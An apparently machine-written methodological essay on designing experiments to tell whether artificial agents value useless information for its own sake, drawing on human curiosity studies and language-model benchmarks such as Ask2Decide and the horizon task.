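Each urn comes up half the time, so a participant who knows the urn also expects $16 on average. The value of information is zero, although learning the urn gives about 0.24 bits about where the money is. In every version of the task, more than half the balls in each urn were marked A, so box A was always the better choice.

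For a larger task, a computer can find both best policies by working backwards from the final rewards. The calculation must cover the whole period over which the agent's rewards count.

When a task is too large to solve exactly, the experimenter can train two new groups of agents, one that always receives the informative signal free and one that always receives the random signal. If the first group earns more, the information has a use. If the groups earn the same, the evidence is less conclusive, because the agents may have missed a use that the test agent has found.

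The payout in the card task varies so much that, using ordinary averages, it would take about 12,300 trials in each condition to estimate the difference in the test agent's own reward with and without the signal to within a quarter of a cent. Reusing the same random draws in both conditions avoids this problem. If the choice is really locked, the payout before subtracting any price for the signal must then match in every pair of trials, so a single mismatch reveals an error in the design.

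The VoI does not have to be exactly zero, as long as the price is clearly higher. If the lock in the two-box task fails once in a hundred trials, the fact is worth 0.03, and an instrumental agent should still refuse to buy it for 0.25.

### How the information can become useful again

Useless information most often becomes useful because it helps the agent in a later trial. Suppose the prize in the two-box task stays in the same box for two trials, and the agent's choice is locked on the left in the first and free in the second. If the agent does not see the payout from the first trial, knowing the prize's location is worth nothing in that trial and 3 in the next. If it does see the payout, it can work out the location without buying anything. Showing the payout whether or not the agent buys the information therefore removes much of the problem, because buying then only lets the agent learn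 the location sooner.

Bennett and colleagues showed participants the outcome either way. In *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress*, Bode, Jiwa and colleagues (2023) used a coin-flip lottery in which participants bid up to 5 cents to learn what they had won. If the bid was too low, the amount stayed hidden but still counted towards their total. This works well for people who know the odds, but an agent that has memory and is uncertain of the odds could use each revealed amount to improve its estimate of how the lottery pays. The card design is safer for such an agent.

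How to wipe an agent's memory between trials depends on the agent. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next, and the experimenter must reset that state. For a language-model agent, the experimenter must start a new conversation and clear any notes, files or stored search results that the agent can reach. Freezing the weights is not enough, because the agent can still adapt through its internal state, its conversation or its stored information.

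A signal can also contain clues about the environment's rules. Participants in the card task might have bought informative cards early on to learn how the cards worked. If so, purchases should have fallen as the session continued, but Bennett and colleagues found no significant change across seven blocks of trials. The same check is useful only for an agent that keeps its memory during the test.

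Differences in timing are easier to overlook. Many training algorithms discount later rewards, so a reward one step away might count for 0.99 of the same reward now. Suppose the locked left box gives an average reward of 7 after five steps, but buying the fact skips those steps. The agent then gains about 0.34 in discounted reward, more than the 0.25 it gives up for the fact. An experimenter who saw only the purchase would wrongly conclude that the agent values information for its own sake, when it bought the fact to get the reward sooner.

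Knowing the outcome early may also save effort. *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety* asked 227 participants to imagine being locked in a room for an hour, with an uncertain outcome at the end. In one scenario, they had a 90% chance of winning $1,000 and could pay $100 to learn the result immediately. Someone who knows the result can plan for one future instead of two. A language model that loses reward for every word of reasoning could likewise lose less reward by reasoning about only one future. The experimenter should therefore remove the penalty for reasoning during the test, or include the possible saving when calculating VoI.

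### Why free information proves little

Bennett and colleagues treat a choice rate of 50% as indifference when information is free. Participants chose the free informative set significantly more often than that. This is good evidence of a preference in people, but the same benchmark does not work for a trained network.

An agent that cares only about reward has no reason to prefer either option when both have the same expected reward. It can ask every time, never ask, or ask only when the offer appears on the left of the screen, and its reward will be the same. The 50% prediction comes from an extra assumption about how people choose. In the models that Bennett and colleagues fitted, the probability of choosing the informative set is

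P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

Δ is the difference in value between the informative and random sets, and β describes how consistently the person picks the better one. When Δ is zero, P is one half. But a network's estimates are rarely exactly equal. Suppose the true value is 7 with or without the fact, but the network estimates 7.01 with it and 7.00 without. If the network always takes the option with the higher estimate, it will choose the fact every time. If taking the fact reduces the reward by 0.25, the estimate with the fact falls to 6.76, and the network will refuse it every time.

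Averaging over many agents does not solve this, because errors that come from training may not cancel out as random errors might. If every agent trained on useful information, all of them may lean slightly towards asking. Language models may also differ in the kinds of information they prefer. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) simulates interviews in which this preference depends on the model. Such a difference could decide which free signals two models choose, even if neither would give up any reward for them.

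Free offers can still show whether an agent can tell the signals apart. If it always picks the informative cards over the random ones when both are free, even after the experimenter swaps their labels and positions, it is responding to some difference between them. But it may not value the informative cards enough to pay for them.

Purchase rates at prices above zero also need a benchmark. Bennett and colleagues tested whether people bought at a rate above zero, using models that allowed for an occasional wrong button press. Many trained agents choose actions partly at random, so a purchase rate of 2% may be due to chance. A better benchmark is how often the agent buys the random signal at the same price. Bennett and colleagues always gave the random signal away, so this requires a small change to their design. The agent should be able to choose the informative signal, the random signal at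 the same price, or neither. An agent that asks whenever it sees any offer will buy both signals, whereas an agent that values information about the outcome should buy only the informative one.

### Does the agent understand that the information is useless?

A buyer may have failed to notice that the information cannot help. Eliaz and Schotter tested this possibility. In their basic version, with the urns in the table above and a fee of $0.50, 18 of 23 participants paid. All 23 then chose box A in the round that counted. About 43% were willing to pay when the fee was $2, a tenth of the prize.

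Eliaz and Schotter asked a second group which box they would choose if they learned that the computer had picked the first urn, and which if it had picked the second. These participants could buy the information only after answering. If people paid only because they had not thought the choice through, this group should have refused. Yet 11 of 21 paid the $0.50, and all 11 had said that they would choose box A in either case. The share who paid fell from 78% in the first group to 52% in the second, which suggests that thinking ahead may stop some purchases, but the drop was not quite statistically significant.

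A third group of 21 participants had to choose a box before they saw the offer, and only one of them paid. Eliaz and Schotter conclude that people want to feel confident in a decision they are about to make, rather than wanting information as such. The participants' comments fit this account. One described paying for "a sense of security", however unnecessary it might be.

Bennett and colleagues reject this as a general explanation, because their participants had no earlier decision to feel confident about and still paid for information. The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Eliaz and Schotter paid their participants soon after they chose, so the information spared them little waiting. In a small follow-up they describe, more people paid for information when the outcome came later, though the increase was not statistically significant. Eliaz and Schotter's information also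 revealed only the odds, while the cards in Bennett and colleagues' experiment revealed the result. An agent might therefore buy information before a decision but not after it, or buy news of the result but not a more accurate estimate of the odds, and a single version of the test would miss this.

Another group saw three urns and could pay to learn whether the computer had picked the middle one, whose share of A balls was halfway between the shares in the other two. Either answer therefore left the chance that the money was in box A unchanged. Five of the 32 participants paid for this answer at least once, which Eliaz and Schotter take as a sign of some confusion. The question is a good control for an artificial agent because it sounds relevant, but its answer doesn't help locate the prize. The answer does reveal something about the urn, though, so an agent that values any fact might buy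 it without being confused.

Practice may not correct a misunderstanding. Eliaz and Schotter gave 24 people the same decision 20 times. Half never bought the information. The other half bought it a total of 40 times in the first five rounds and 34 times in the last five, with no significant downward trend over the session. Someone who buys the information, picks box A and wins cannot see that they would have won without it. An agent with a false belief has the same problem, unless the experimenter also shows it the results of comparable trials without the information.

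### Prices that an agent has to discover

People in these experiments are usually told what they would give up for information, while animals have to find out by trying the options. Embrey, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning*, point out that this makes the animal results harder to interpret, since a pigeon that gives up food for information may not know that it is doing so. A network that learned only from reward is in much the same position, but an experimenter can tell a language model what it would give up.

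Embrey and colleagues tested people under conditions closer to those the animals faced. Participants repeatedly chose between Find Out Now, which immediately showed whether they would win points after 20 seconds, and Keep It Secret, which did not. They knew that each option had a 50% chance of a win, but not that wins averaged 80 points with Find Out Now and 120 with Keep It Secret. Choosing to know early therefore reduced their expected points by a third. A separate group chose between a square and a triangle that had the same payoffs but gave no advance information.

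This second group matters because anyone who has to discover the payoffs will sometimes try the worse option. In the first experiment, with 99 participants, the odds of choosing the worse option were 1.76 times as high when it provided information. In the second, with 253 participants, they were 1.46 times as high. Participants in both groups chose the worse option less often as they gained experience. An experimenter looking only at the early trials of one group could easily mistake learning about the payoffs for giving up reward to get information.

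Embrey and colleagues also asked participants how many points each option gave. If information had made the worse option seem to give more points than it did, people might have chosen it without meaning to give anything up. They found no consistent sign of this, but the estimates were poor. In the first experiment they had to exclude 19 participants for giving impossible or implausible answers. The results therefore make it less likely that people chose the worse option because they misjudged how many points they were giving up, but do not rule it out.

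### Checking what an agent has understood

An artificial agent allows more thorough checks than a questionnaire. In the two-box task, where the choice is locked on the left and the fact costs 0.25, the experimenter can run these:

| What the agent has to understand | Check | Sign of a misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| The lock | Show it free of charge that the prize is on the right, and leave a dead "switch" button that costs 0.1 to press | It presses the button |
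| The price | Offer a choice between rewards of 7 and 6.75, with no information attached | It often takes 6.75 |
| The informative signal | Give it the signal free when its choice is not locked | It does not open the box that the signal indicates |
| The random signal | Give it the signal free when its choice is not locked | It follows the signal instead of opening the left box |

The first check is particularly sensitive to doubts about the lock. An agent that buys the fact for 0.25 because it thinks the lock might fail must put the chance of failure above 8%. Once it knows that the prize is on the right, it should pay 0.1 to press the button even if it puts that chance at only 1%. So an agent that buys the fact but never presses the button probably isn't buying it because it doubts the lock. This inference requires that the agent has learned what the button does, for instance from unlocked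 trials in which the button worked.

An experimenter can describe the task to a language model and ask it to calculate its expected reward with and without the fact. A correct answer is useful evidence, but it does not guarantee that the model will act on it. *From Search to Decision* (2026) treats recognising uncertainty, deciding to look something up and judging whether the search is worthwhile as separate decisions, and a model may be good at one and poor at another. The offer itself can also mislead, because a model that finds a search tool in its instructions may reasonably assume that someone wants it to use the tool.

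Asking the question may also change the behavior, as it may have in Eliaz and Schotter's second group. The experimenter can avoid this by asking in one conversation and making the offer in another, which is impossible with a human participant. Comparing purchases made in the separate conversation with those made straight after the calculation would show how much the model had overlooked.

### What a purchase rules out

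Suppose an agent passes these checks, buys the fact for 0.25 in locked trials, and almost never buys the random signal at that price. If the VoI is below 0.25, the agent cannot be correctly valuing the fact for its use alone. Buying the fact but rarely the random signal also counts against random choice and a habit of accepting every offer. If the agent values information at a constant λ per bit, λ must be at least 0.28, because the fact carries 0.88 bits.

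The agent may still have a narrower habit of consulting one familiar source and ignoring the random one. Giving both signals new labels makes this less likely, although the agent then has to learn or be told what the labels mean. The agent may also hold a false belief unrelated to the lock, such as that facts collected now will earn reward later. Comparing the purchase with matched offers of useful information, and then raising the price, can narrow the possibilities further.

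A refusal at one price doesn't show that the agent would refuse at a lower one. If the agent understands the offer and declines to pay 0.25, λ is probably below 0.28 for this kind of fact, but it could still be 0.1.

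## Comparing useful and useless versions of the same information

An agent may buy a useless fact because it buys anything that resembles the useful facts it saw in training. To test this, the experimenter can offer the agent two versions of the same fact, one that can change its best action and one that cannot, and compare how often it buys each. Both versions should have the same wording, length, price, number of bits and delay before the reward.

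The free and locked versions of the two-box task come close to comparing useful and useless versions of the same information. But the agent has to see the lock, so the trials look different, and it also has less to do in a locked trial.

A tighter design uses a pair of red boxes and a pair of blue boxes. Each pair hides a prize of 10, which is in the left box with probability 0.7. The agent opens one red box, the computer always opens the left blue box, and the agent keeps whatever both boxes contain. "The red prize is on the left" and "the blue prize is on the left" have the same form, carry the same number of bits and are about equal prizes, but only the first can help the agent choose. Randomly swapping the colours' roles between trials cancels out any preference for one colour.

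The experimenter should offer the two facts in separate trials. If the agent could buy only one of them, its choice wouldn't show whether it values information for its own sake, because an agent that does would still pick the useful fact, which provides the same number of bits and 3 more reward.

The same agent should be offered both versions, in random order, with its memory wiped between trials. Any general tendency to accept offers then affects both purchase rates and largely cancels out of the difference between them. If the agent buys about half the time, estimating that difference to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 770 offers of each version.

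### What each explanation predicts

The comparison gives the difference between the two asking rates and the rate at which the agent asks for the useless fact. An agent that correctly values information only for its use should show a large difference and ask for the useless fact no more often than for a random signal. An agent that asks out of habit should ask for both versions of the fact equally often, since the cue is the same.

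The other two explanations are harder to tell apart. An agent with λ = 0.5 would buy the useless version at a price of 0.25 and refuse it at 1, as the matching reference agents do. So would an agent that wrongly believes it has a one in ten chance of choosing the blue box too.

Their purchases separate when the experimenter varies the odds and the prize. The mistaken agent's demand for the useless fact depends on what the fact would be worth if it could use it, while the demand of an agent with a constant λ depends on the bits:

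| Chance of left, and prize | Value if usable | Bits | Most an agent with λ = 0.5 pays for the useless version | Most the mistaken agent pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, prize 10 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 0.7, prize 100 | 30 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 3.00 |
| 0.5, prize 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.95, prize 20 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Testing several such pairs is therefore much more informative than repeating one pair many times. An agent that likes facts about large prizes would still look like the mistaken agent, so the table is not enough to settle every case.

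An agent that asks for the useful version much more often may still not be working out what the fact is worth. If useful facts always came with a green light in training, a habit of asking whenever the light is green would produce the same difference. The test should therefore include a case where the fact is useless for a reason the agent never encountered in training.

### Ask2Decide and its twins

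*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to language models. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, contains 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and a set of incomplete or outdated records. A simulated operator has four to eight further facts, for instance that vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 10:00. The agent can question the operator before submitting a plan, but the operator answers only questions about specific objects, not general ones such as "any other constraints?"

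Optimisation software then calculates how much each hidden fact matters. A plan that cannot be carried out has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible plan, capped at 1. For each fact, the solver compares two versions of the problem, one with the fact and one without it, and finds the minimax regret:

Δ = min_x max{ℓ(x; without the fact), ℓ(x; with the fact)}

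Here *x* is a plan and ℓ is its loss. The solver looks for the plan with the best worst-case result across the two problems. If Δ is zero, one plan is best in both problems, so learning which problem it faces cannot help the agent, however likely each one is. A positive Δ is a rougher guide because regret ignores probabilities. A fact with a high regret is worth almost nothing to an agent already nearly certain of it.

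The value of a fact can also depend on what else the agent knows. The solver therefore calculates the regret twice, once as if the agent knew only the records and once as if it knew every other hidden fact. In a task about planning shared rides, a 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of zero in the first case and 0.141 in the second. Tang and colleagues call a fact relevant if either figure is positive.

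Many relevant facts in the benchmark have a twin, which is a fact of the same form about another object. Both figures are zero for each of the 95 twins. In the ride task, for example, vehicle 1's early return changes the best plan, but a requirement that vehicle 2 be back by 10:40 does not.

A fact can change the reward without changing the decision. In the two-box task, learning that the prize is 8 instead of 10 lowers the expected reward from 7 to 5.6, but the left box is still the better choice. Ask2Decide has a more realistic case, in which the agent plans a blend of candy. The best possible profit is $2,800 at today's price of glucose syrup, but would have been $3,250 at the price in the records. An agent that knows the other facts would choose the same blend at either price, so asking about the syrup price would not recover the $450 difference, and the price has a regret of zero in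 that situation.

The price of maltose changes the best blend. At the old price, the best profit would have been $5,110, or $2,310 more than it is today. Yet the regret is only 0.093, so some blend comes within 9.3% of the best profit at either price. Most of the fall in profit would therefore happen whatever the agent knew. An experimenter who ranked facts by their effect on profit would greatly overstate the value of asking about maltose and would wrongly label the syrup price useful.

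Tang and colleagues tested four models on all 43 tasks and recorded what each had learned before submitting its first plan:

| Model | Relevant facts uncovered | Twins uncovered | Relevant facts asked about | Twins asked about | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% | 39% | 27% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% | 36% | 31% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 36% | 29% | 5.9 |
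| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0.6 |

GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything. The other three models uncovered 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the twins. These figures include facts that the operator volunteered, so the columns for facts the model asked about better measure what it was looking for. The gap between relevant facts and twins is small on either measure, at 5 to 12 percentage points.

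On 17 larger tasks, the gap disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but uncovered 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

Even the overall gap is uncertain for any single model. GPT-6.1 Sol's gap was 11 points, with a margin of error of about 13 if each fact is treated as an independent observation. Comparing facts within the same task may reduce that margin, and all three models that asked regularly had gaps in the same direction. But Tang and colleagues ran each model only once per task.

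### Why asking about twins does not reveal a taste for information

The models had good reason to look for the relevant facts. When Tang and colleagues supplied every fact at the start, 5–28% of the first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 58–98% when the models had to ask. GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss was 0.03 with all the facts and 0.60 without them, so it could usually solve the problem when it had the facts it needed.

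Valuing information for its own sake might explain some of the questions about twins, but not why the models failed to ask about so many relevant facts. The models also asked fewer questions than they could have. Asking questions did not reduce the reward, and the operator could send up to 15 messages per task, but Gemini 3.8 Flash asked only 3.9 questions on average. An agent that strongly valued information for its own sake would probably have asked more. More likely, the models could not work out which facts mattered, which is hard on the larger tasks because the agent has to consider how the best plan would change under many possible answers.

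Some questions about twins may have been sensible, because the agent doesn't know the answer when it asks. Vehicle 2's actual deadline of 10:40 leaves the best plan unchanged, but a deadline of 10:00 might have changed it. If the agent thought 10:00 was possible, the question was worth asking. For most facts, the solver compares only the value in the records with the true value. In some of the earlier tasks, it also checks other plausible values.

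A test of motive needs questions that are useless whatever the answer. The blue boxes meet this condition because the computer opens the left one regardless. Ask2Decide would come closer to such a test if the experimenter told the model which questions could not affect the plan, charged for each question, and checked whether the model still asked them. If it stopped, it had probably misjudged which of its earlier questions were relevant. If it kept asking despite the charge, the reason could be a taste for information, a habit of asking, or distrust of what the experimenter had told it.

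### The horizon task

Psychologists change the usefulness of the same information in a different way. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes the horizon task, in which a participant plays a series of games with two slot machines. Each machine's payouts vary around an average that the participant does not know. The first four choices in each game are forced. In some games, the participant has to play one machine once and the other three times, so playing the less-used machine again will usually teach them more. After the forced choices in each game, the participant gets either one free choice or six.

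The first free choice is the important one because the two kinds of game provide the same information up to that point. Participants can use what they learn from it in all five later choices in one kind of game, but not in the other, where no choices follow.

As in the bandit task, each pull yields both a payout and information, so it takes a model to separate the two motives. In simplified form, the probability of choosing the more informative machine is

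P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(D + A)/σ))

D is how much better that machine's average payout has been so far, in points. A is the information bonus, the number of points by which the participant favours the informative machine regardless of payouts. σ is decision noise, which measures how loosely choices follow D and A. Psychologists call an increase in A directed exploration and an increase in σ random exploration.

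An information bonus (A) and decision noise (σ) are easy to confuse. Suppose the informative machine has paid 8 points less on average. With A = 0 and σ = 4, the participant chooses it 12% of the time. Raising either A to 4 or σ to 8, with the other unchanged, increases this to 27%. But when the informative machine has paid 8 points more, the participant with the bonus chooses it 95% of the time and the noisy participant only 73%. A test should therefore include both games where the informative machine has paid more and games where it has paid less.

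If A is higher with six free choices than with one, that suggests the agent values information for its use. If A is above zero even with a single free choice, the agent may value information for its own sake, but good statistical reasoning can give the same result. Suppose the machines' true averages have a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 8, and each machine's payouts also have a standard deviation of 8 around its own average. One machine has paid 40 on its only pull, and the other has averaged 42 over three pulls. The first has the lower observed average, but a single low payout is weak evidence of a bad machine, so the best estimates of the true averages are 45 for the first and 44 for the second. An agent that picks the first machine is maximising its expected reward on the next pull.

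The bias reverses when payouts are high, so the experimenter should balance games with high and low payouts. Because the bias affects both kinds of game equally, the change in A between them is more trustworthy than A in games with a single free choice.

### Is random exploration really random?

Luo and colleagues combined data from 1,392 participants. Both the information bonus and the decision noise were higher with six free choices than with one. People therefore favoured the informative machine more, and chose more variably, when the information was more useful.

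σ absorbs everything the model fails to predict, so a participant following a complicated but consistent rule will look random. If people use more complicated rules in longer games, the noise result might partly reflect the model's simplicity rather than random exploration.

To test this, Luo and colleagues trained seven kinds of neural network to predict the choices. If longer games contained more hidden structure, the networks should have narrowed the gap in predictability between the two kinds of game. The table compares how often the models correctly predicted the first free choice:

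| Model | One free choice | Six free choices | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, one fit for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% | 7.5 |
| Neural networks, identity unknown | 81.1% | 73.1% | 8.0 |
| Neural networks, identity known | 81.9% | 75.9% | 6.0 |
| Neural networks, first game only | 82.8% | 75.3% | 7.5 |

The gap remained in every case, including when some networks could carry information over from earlier games. In games with six free choices, people also became more predictable as the game went on and what they learned had less future use. Luo and colleagues conclude that the simplicity of the standard model cannot fully explain the extra variability. This is reasonable, but the networks could find patterns only in the data they received, so a rule based on other information would still have looked like noise.

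An experimenter can often read an artificial agent's choice probabilities directly, or repeat the same game many times from the same internal state. But an agent that always responds identically to the same input may respond very differently when the machines are renamed. Rentschler and Roberts suspect that such erratic estimates explain some of the exploration in their transformer. The experimenter should therefore also repeat each game with the names swapped.

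### Language models in the horizon task

*Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023), an early study of a language model, found that GPT-3 earned more than people in the horizon task but showed no sign of directed exploration. A model can score well by choosing the better-looking machine more reliably than people do, without responding to the future use of information.

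*S1CogBench* (2026) compares seven open models on several psychological tasks. In the horizon task, a model called Nox earned the most, averaging 56.21, and was also the best at predicting human choices. Neither result shows whether Nox's first free choice depends on how many choices remain. Its skill at predicting people could also confuse the interpretation, because a model that imitates human players will show a human information bonus regardless of what it gains from the information.

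*S1CogBench* also includes Mouselab, a planning task in which people pay to reveal values before they choose a route, though the models could reveal them for free. Qwen revealed 15.5 values per episode and earned 17.40, close to the 17.55 it would have earned by revealing everything. Revealing nearly everything was therefore a good policy, so telling whether Qwen valued the information for its own sake or for its use would require a matched set of values that had no bearing on the route.

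The horizon task is easy to give to a language model as text. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) uses a version that includes the sentence "There are 5 trials in this game" before a game with four forced choices and one free one. Changing the 5 to 10 makes the same information useful without changing the rest of the prompt. Another version in the paper replaces the number with "some". This version would be a good control because an agent that cannot tell how many choices remain has no basis for treating the two kinds of game differently.

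A model that responds weakly to the number of remaining choices may do so because it is bad at choosing evidence. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* separates choosing what to observe from drawing conclusions from it, and finds that extended reasoning greatly improves how models draw conclusions but only modestly improves how they choose observations. *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* reports a more noticeable change in other slot-machine tasks, where thinking before answering moves models towards a human-like mix of directed and random exploration. These findings are compatible because a model can explore in a more human way without choosing much better observations. They suggest that a test of motive should run each model with and without extended reasoning. If a model stops seeking useless information when it reasons at length, it most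 likely sought it before because it had failed to work out that the information was useless.

### A key without a door

Another way to make something useless is to remove the obstacle that gave it a use. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B as an agent moving through a small grid towards a goal. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent had to collect a key first. It always collected the key and reached the goal. The next version removed the door but kept the key. The agent still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

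In a third version, two equally short paths led to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in a matched grid with no key. This suggests that the agent was attracted to the key, but collecting it didn't require a longer path, and the agent may have preferred that path anyway. The right baseline is how often the agent took the same path in the grid without a key.

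The agent's interest in the key could simply have come from its instructions. Even when there was no door, the prompt described how keys and doors work and emphasized that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. Arghal and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The results would fit a habit learned in training, a mistaken expectation that the key would be useful, or a taste for collecting keys. Removing the paragraph about doors from the prompt would be an easy way to test the first two.

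The key also gave no information, because the agent could see the whole grid from the start. An equivalent test for information could use a signpost. In training, the signpost is two steps off the path and shows which of two corridors is open. In the test, the signpost is still there, but the agent can see that both corridors are open and equally long. Visits to the signpost are meaningful only when compared with visits to a blank post in the same place.

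### Calls to irrelevant tools

Language-model agents sometimes call software tools that cannot help. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave models questions along with only irrelevant tools, so the correct response was to call none. Leading models responded correctly 80.2% of the time and open-source models 62.5% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues attribute these irrelevant tool calls to poor reasoning about what the tools can do, which means the agent wrongly expects them to be useful. The agent would make the same calls if it habitually used any available tool, or if it assumed the user supplied the tools because they were needed. It is less plausible that the agent wants information about the question, because an irrelevant tool provides none, but it could still want new output of any kind.

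A matched design would rule out some explanations. Suppose one tool reports the weather and another converts currencies, and the experimenter pairs each with questions about both subjects. The same tool descriptions and questions then appear in both useful and useless combinations, so a general preference for one tool would affect both. If the model calls the currency tool as often for questions about rain as for those about exchange rates, it is ignoring relevance.

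A second experiment by Zeng and colleagues comes close to a comparison within one agent. They gave models a Python interpreter for school mathematics problems and classed a problem as easy if a model could solve it at least half the time without the tool, and hard otherwise. Across six leading models, access to the tool lowered accuracy on easy problems by 6.8 percentage points and raised it on hard ones by 29.6. Yet the models used the tool nearly as often on easy problems (0.53 calls per problem) as on hard ones (0.58). Chance would exaggerate both changes in accuracy if the same attempts were used to sort the problems and to measure accuracy without the tool. Even so, the models appear to have adjusted their tool use very little according to how much it helped.

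Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem during training in which only the final answer affected its reward. Zeng and colleagues point out that when calls carry no penalty, a model maximises its reward by making any call that improves its chance of a correct answer, however slightly. The increase is therefore consistent with the model valuing tool calls purely for their use, and only a penalty for each call could show how much the model valued the extra ones.

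## Raising the price of information

An agent that buys a useless fact for 0.25 might refuse it at 0.30 or still buy it at 5. An experimenter can offer the fact at many prices to find the price at which the agent stops buying, then test whether that price changes when the fact becomes more useful, carries more bits or concerns a larger prize.

### From single purchases to a price curve

The procedure has four steps:

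1. Choose a currency that the agent demonstrably cares about, such as reward subtracted from its payout. With no information on offer, the agent should reliably prefer more of the currency to less.
2. Offer the fact at a range of prices in random order, and wipe the agent's memory between trials.
3. Offer the useful and the useless version of the fact at every price.
4. Fit a curve to the share of offers that the agent accepts at each price.

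If the price rose steadily instead, an agent with memory might keep buying just because it had bought the last time. Without the third step, if the useless fact always cost between 2 and 5 and the useful one between 0 and 2, an agent that looked only at the price would seem to care about usefulness.

The curve comes from adding some randomness to the earlier rule that an agent buys when VoI + λ × bits exceeds the price:

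P(buy) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(VoI + λ × bits − price)))

As before, β describes how consistently the agent takes the better option. The agent has a one-half probability of buying at its indifference price, which is VoI + λ × bits. In the two-box task, an agent with λ = 0.5 has an indifference price of 0.44 for the useless fact and 3.44 for the useful one. With β = 10, it buys the useless fact 87% of the time at a price of 0.25, 36% of the time at 0.50 and almost never at 1. Its curve for the useful fact has the same shape, but at prices 3 higher.

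For an agent this consistent, about 200 offers at prices spread evenly from 0 to 1 would locate the 0.44 to within roughly 0.05. An agent that always takes the option with the higher estimate has a step instead of a curve, and repeated halving finds it quickly. Ten offers, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, narrow a range of 0 to 8 to less than 0.01. But halving is reliable only if the agent never starts buying again at a higher price. A neural network might, so the experimenter should first try a coarse set of prices across the whole range.

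The experimenter should look at the whole curve of purchase rate against price, as well as the indifference price. Some agents act at random on a fixed share of trials, so their purchase rate never reaches 0% or 100%. The fitted curve then needs a floor and a ceiling, or it will underestimate how consistent the agent is on the other trials. An agent that buys 60% of the time at every price has no indifference price. Bennett and colleagues' participants, by contrast, bought less often at higher prices, as the formula predicts.

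### Telling a taste for information from a false belief

An indifference price of 0.44 for a useless fact doesn't show that an agent values the fact for its own sake. If the fact would be worth 3 when used, an agent that wrongly believes it has a 15% chance of using it will pay almost the same amount, 0.15 × 3 = 0.45.

Two changes to the offer distinguish this mistaken agent from one with λ = 0.5. The first raises the prize tenfold, to 100. As with the matched pairs of facts, the mistaken agent's price rises in proportion, to 4.50, while the other agent still pays 0.44.

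The second change adds information that has no bearing on the reward. Suppose the message also gives the colour of a ribbon on the prize, which is equally likely to be any of four colours and so adds 2 bits. The agent with λ = 0.5 now pays 1.44, while the mistaken agent still pays 0.45, as long as it doesn't expect the ribbon's colour to help too. The original message should also mention a ribbon, but one whose colour never varies, so that the two messages are equally long.

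The table gives the indifference prices of five agents:

| Agent | Useful fact, prize 10 | Useless fact, prize 10 | Useless fact, prize 100 | Useless fact, prize 10, with 2 added bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values information correctly and only for its use | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| λ = 0.5 for any information | 3.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| Sees a 15% chance of using the useless fact | 3.00 | 0.45 | 4.50 | 0.45 |
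| Values only information about its reward, in proportion to the prize | 3.44 | 0.44 | 4.41 | 0.44 |
| Buys whenever the price is below 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The last agent is easy to recognise once price and usefulness vary separately. Its purchases depend on price, unlike those of an agent that asks on a cue at any price. But how much it buys at each price stays the same however useful or informative the fact is. Training could produce this behaviour if useful facts nearly always cost less than 2.

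An unknown agent may have several motives at once. A slightly larger model allows for this by splitting the indifference price of a useless fact into three parts:

indifference price = q × U + λ × bits + c

Here *U* is what the fact would be worth if the agent could use it, *q* is the probability the agent wrongly assigns to being able to use it, and *c* is a flat amount the agent will pay for any offer. The three useless offers in the table are enough to find *q*, *λ* and *c*. Suppose the agent's indifference prices are 0.60 for the basic offer, 3.30 with the larger prize and 0.90 with the added bits. The larger prize raises *U* by 27 and the price by 2.70, so *q* is 0.10. The added bits raise the price by 0.30, so *λ* is 0.15. That leaves about 0.17 for *c*.

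### When the stakes control fails

The larger prize distinguishes the two motives only if a taste for information doesn't grow with the stakes. It may well grow, as it does in Bennett and colleagues' penalty model. The fourth agent in the table has this kind of taste, and cares about its reward but not about ribbons. Its prices for all three offers of useless information are almost the same as the mistaken agent's.

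Changing the odds can still distinguish the mistaken agent from the fourth agent. With a prize of 10, if the left box has a 0.5 chance of holding the prize, the fact would be worth 5 to an agent that could use it. If the chance is 0.95, it would be worth only 0.5. The mistaken agent's price therefore falls by a factor of ten, from 0.75 to 0.075. The information gained falls only from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, so the fourth agent's price falls by a factor of 3.5, from 0.50 to 0.14.

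A false belief about locked trials has no effect when the agent is free to choose, so the mistaken agent pays exactly 3 for the useful fact, whereas an agent with a taste for information pays 3.44. This difference is weak evidence on its own, because a network that overestimated the value of useful facts by 15% would pay about 3.45.

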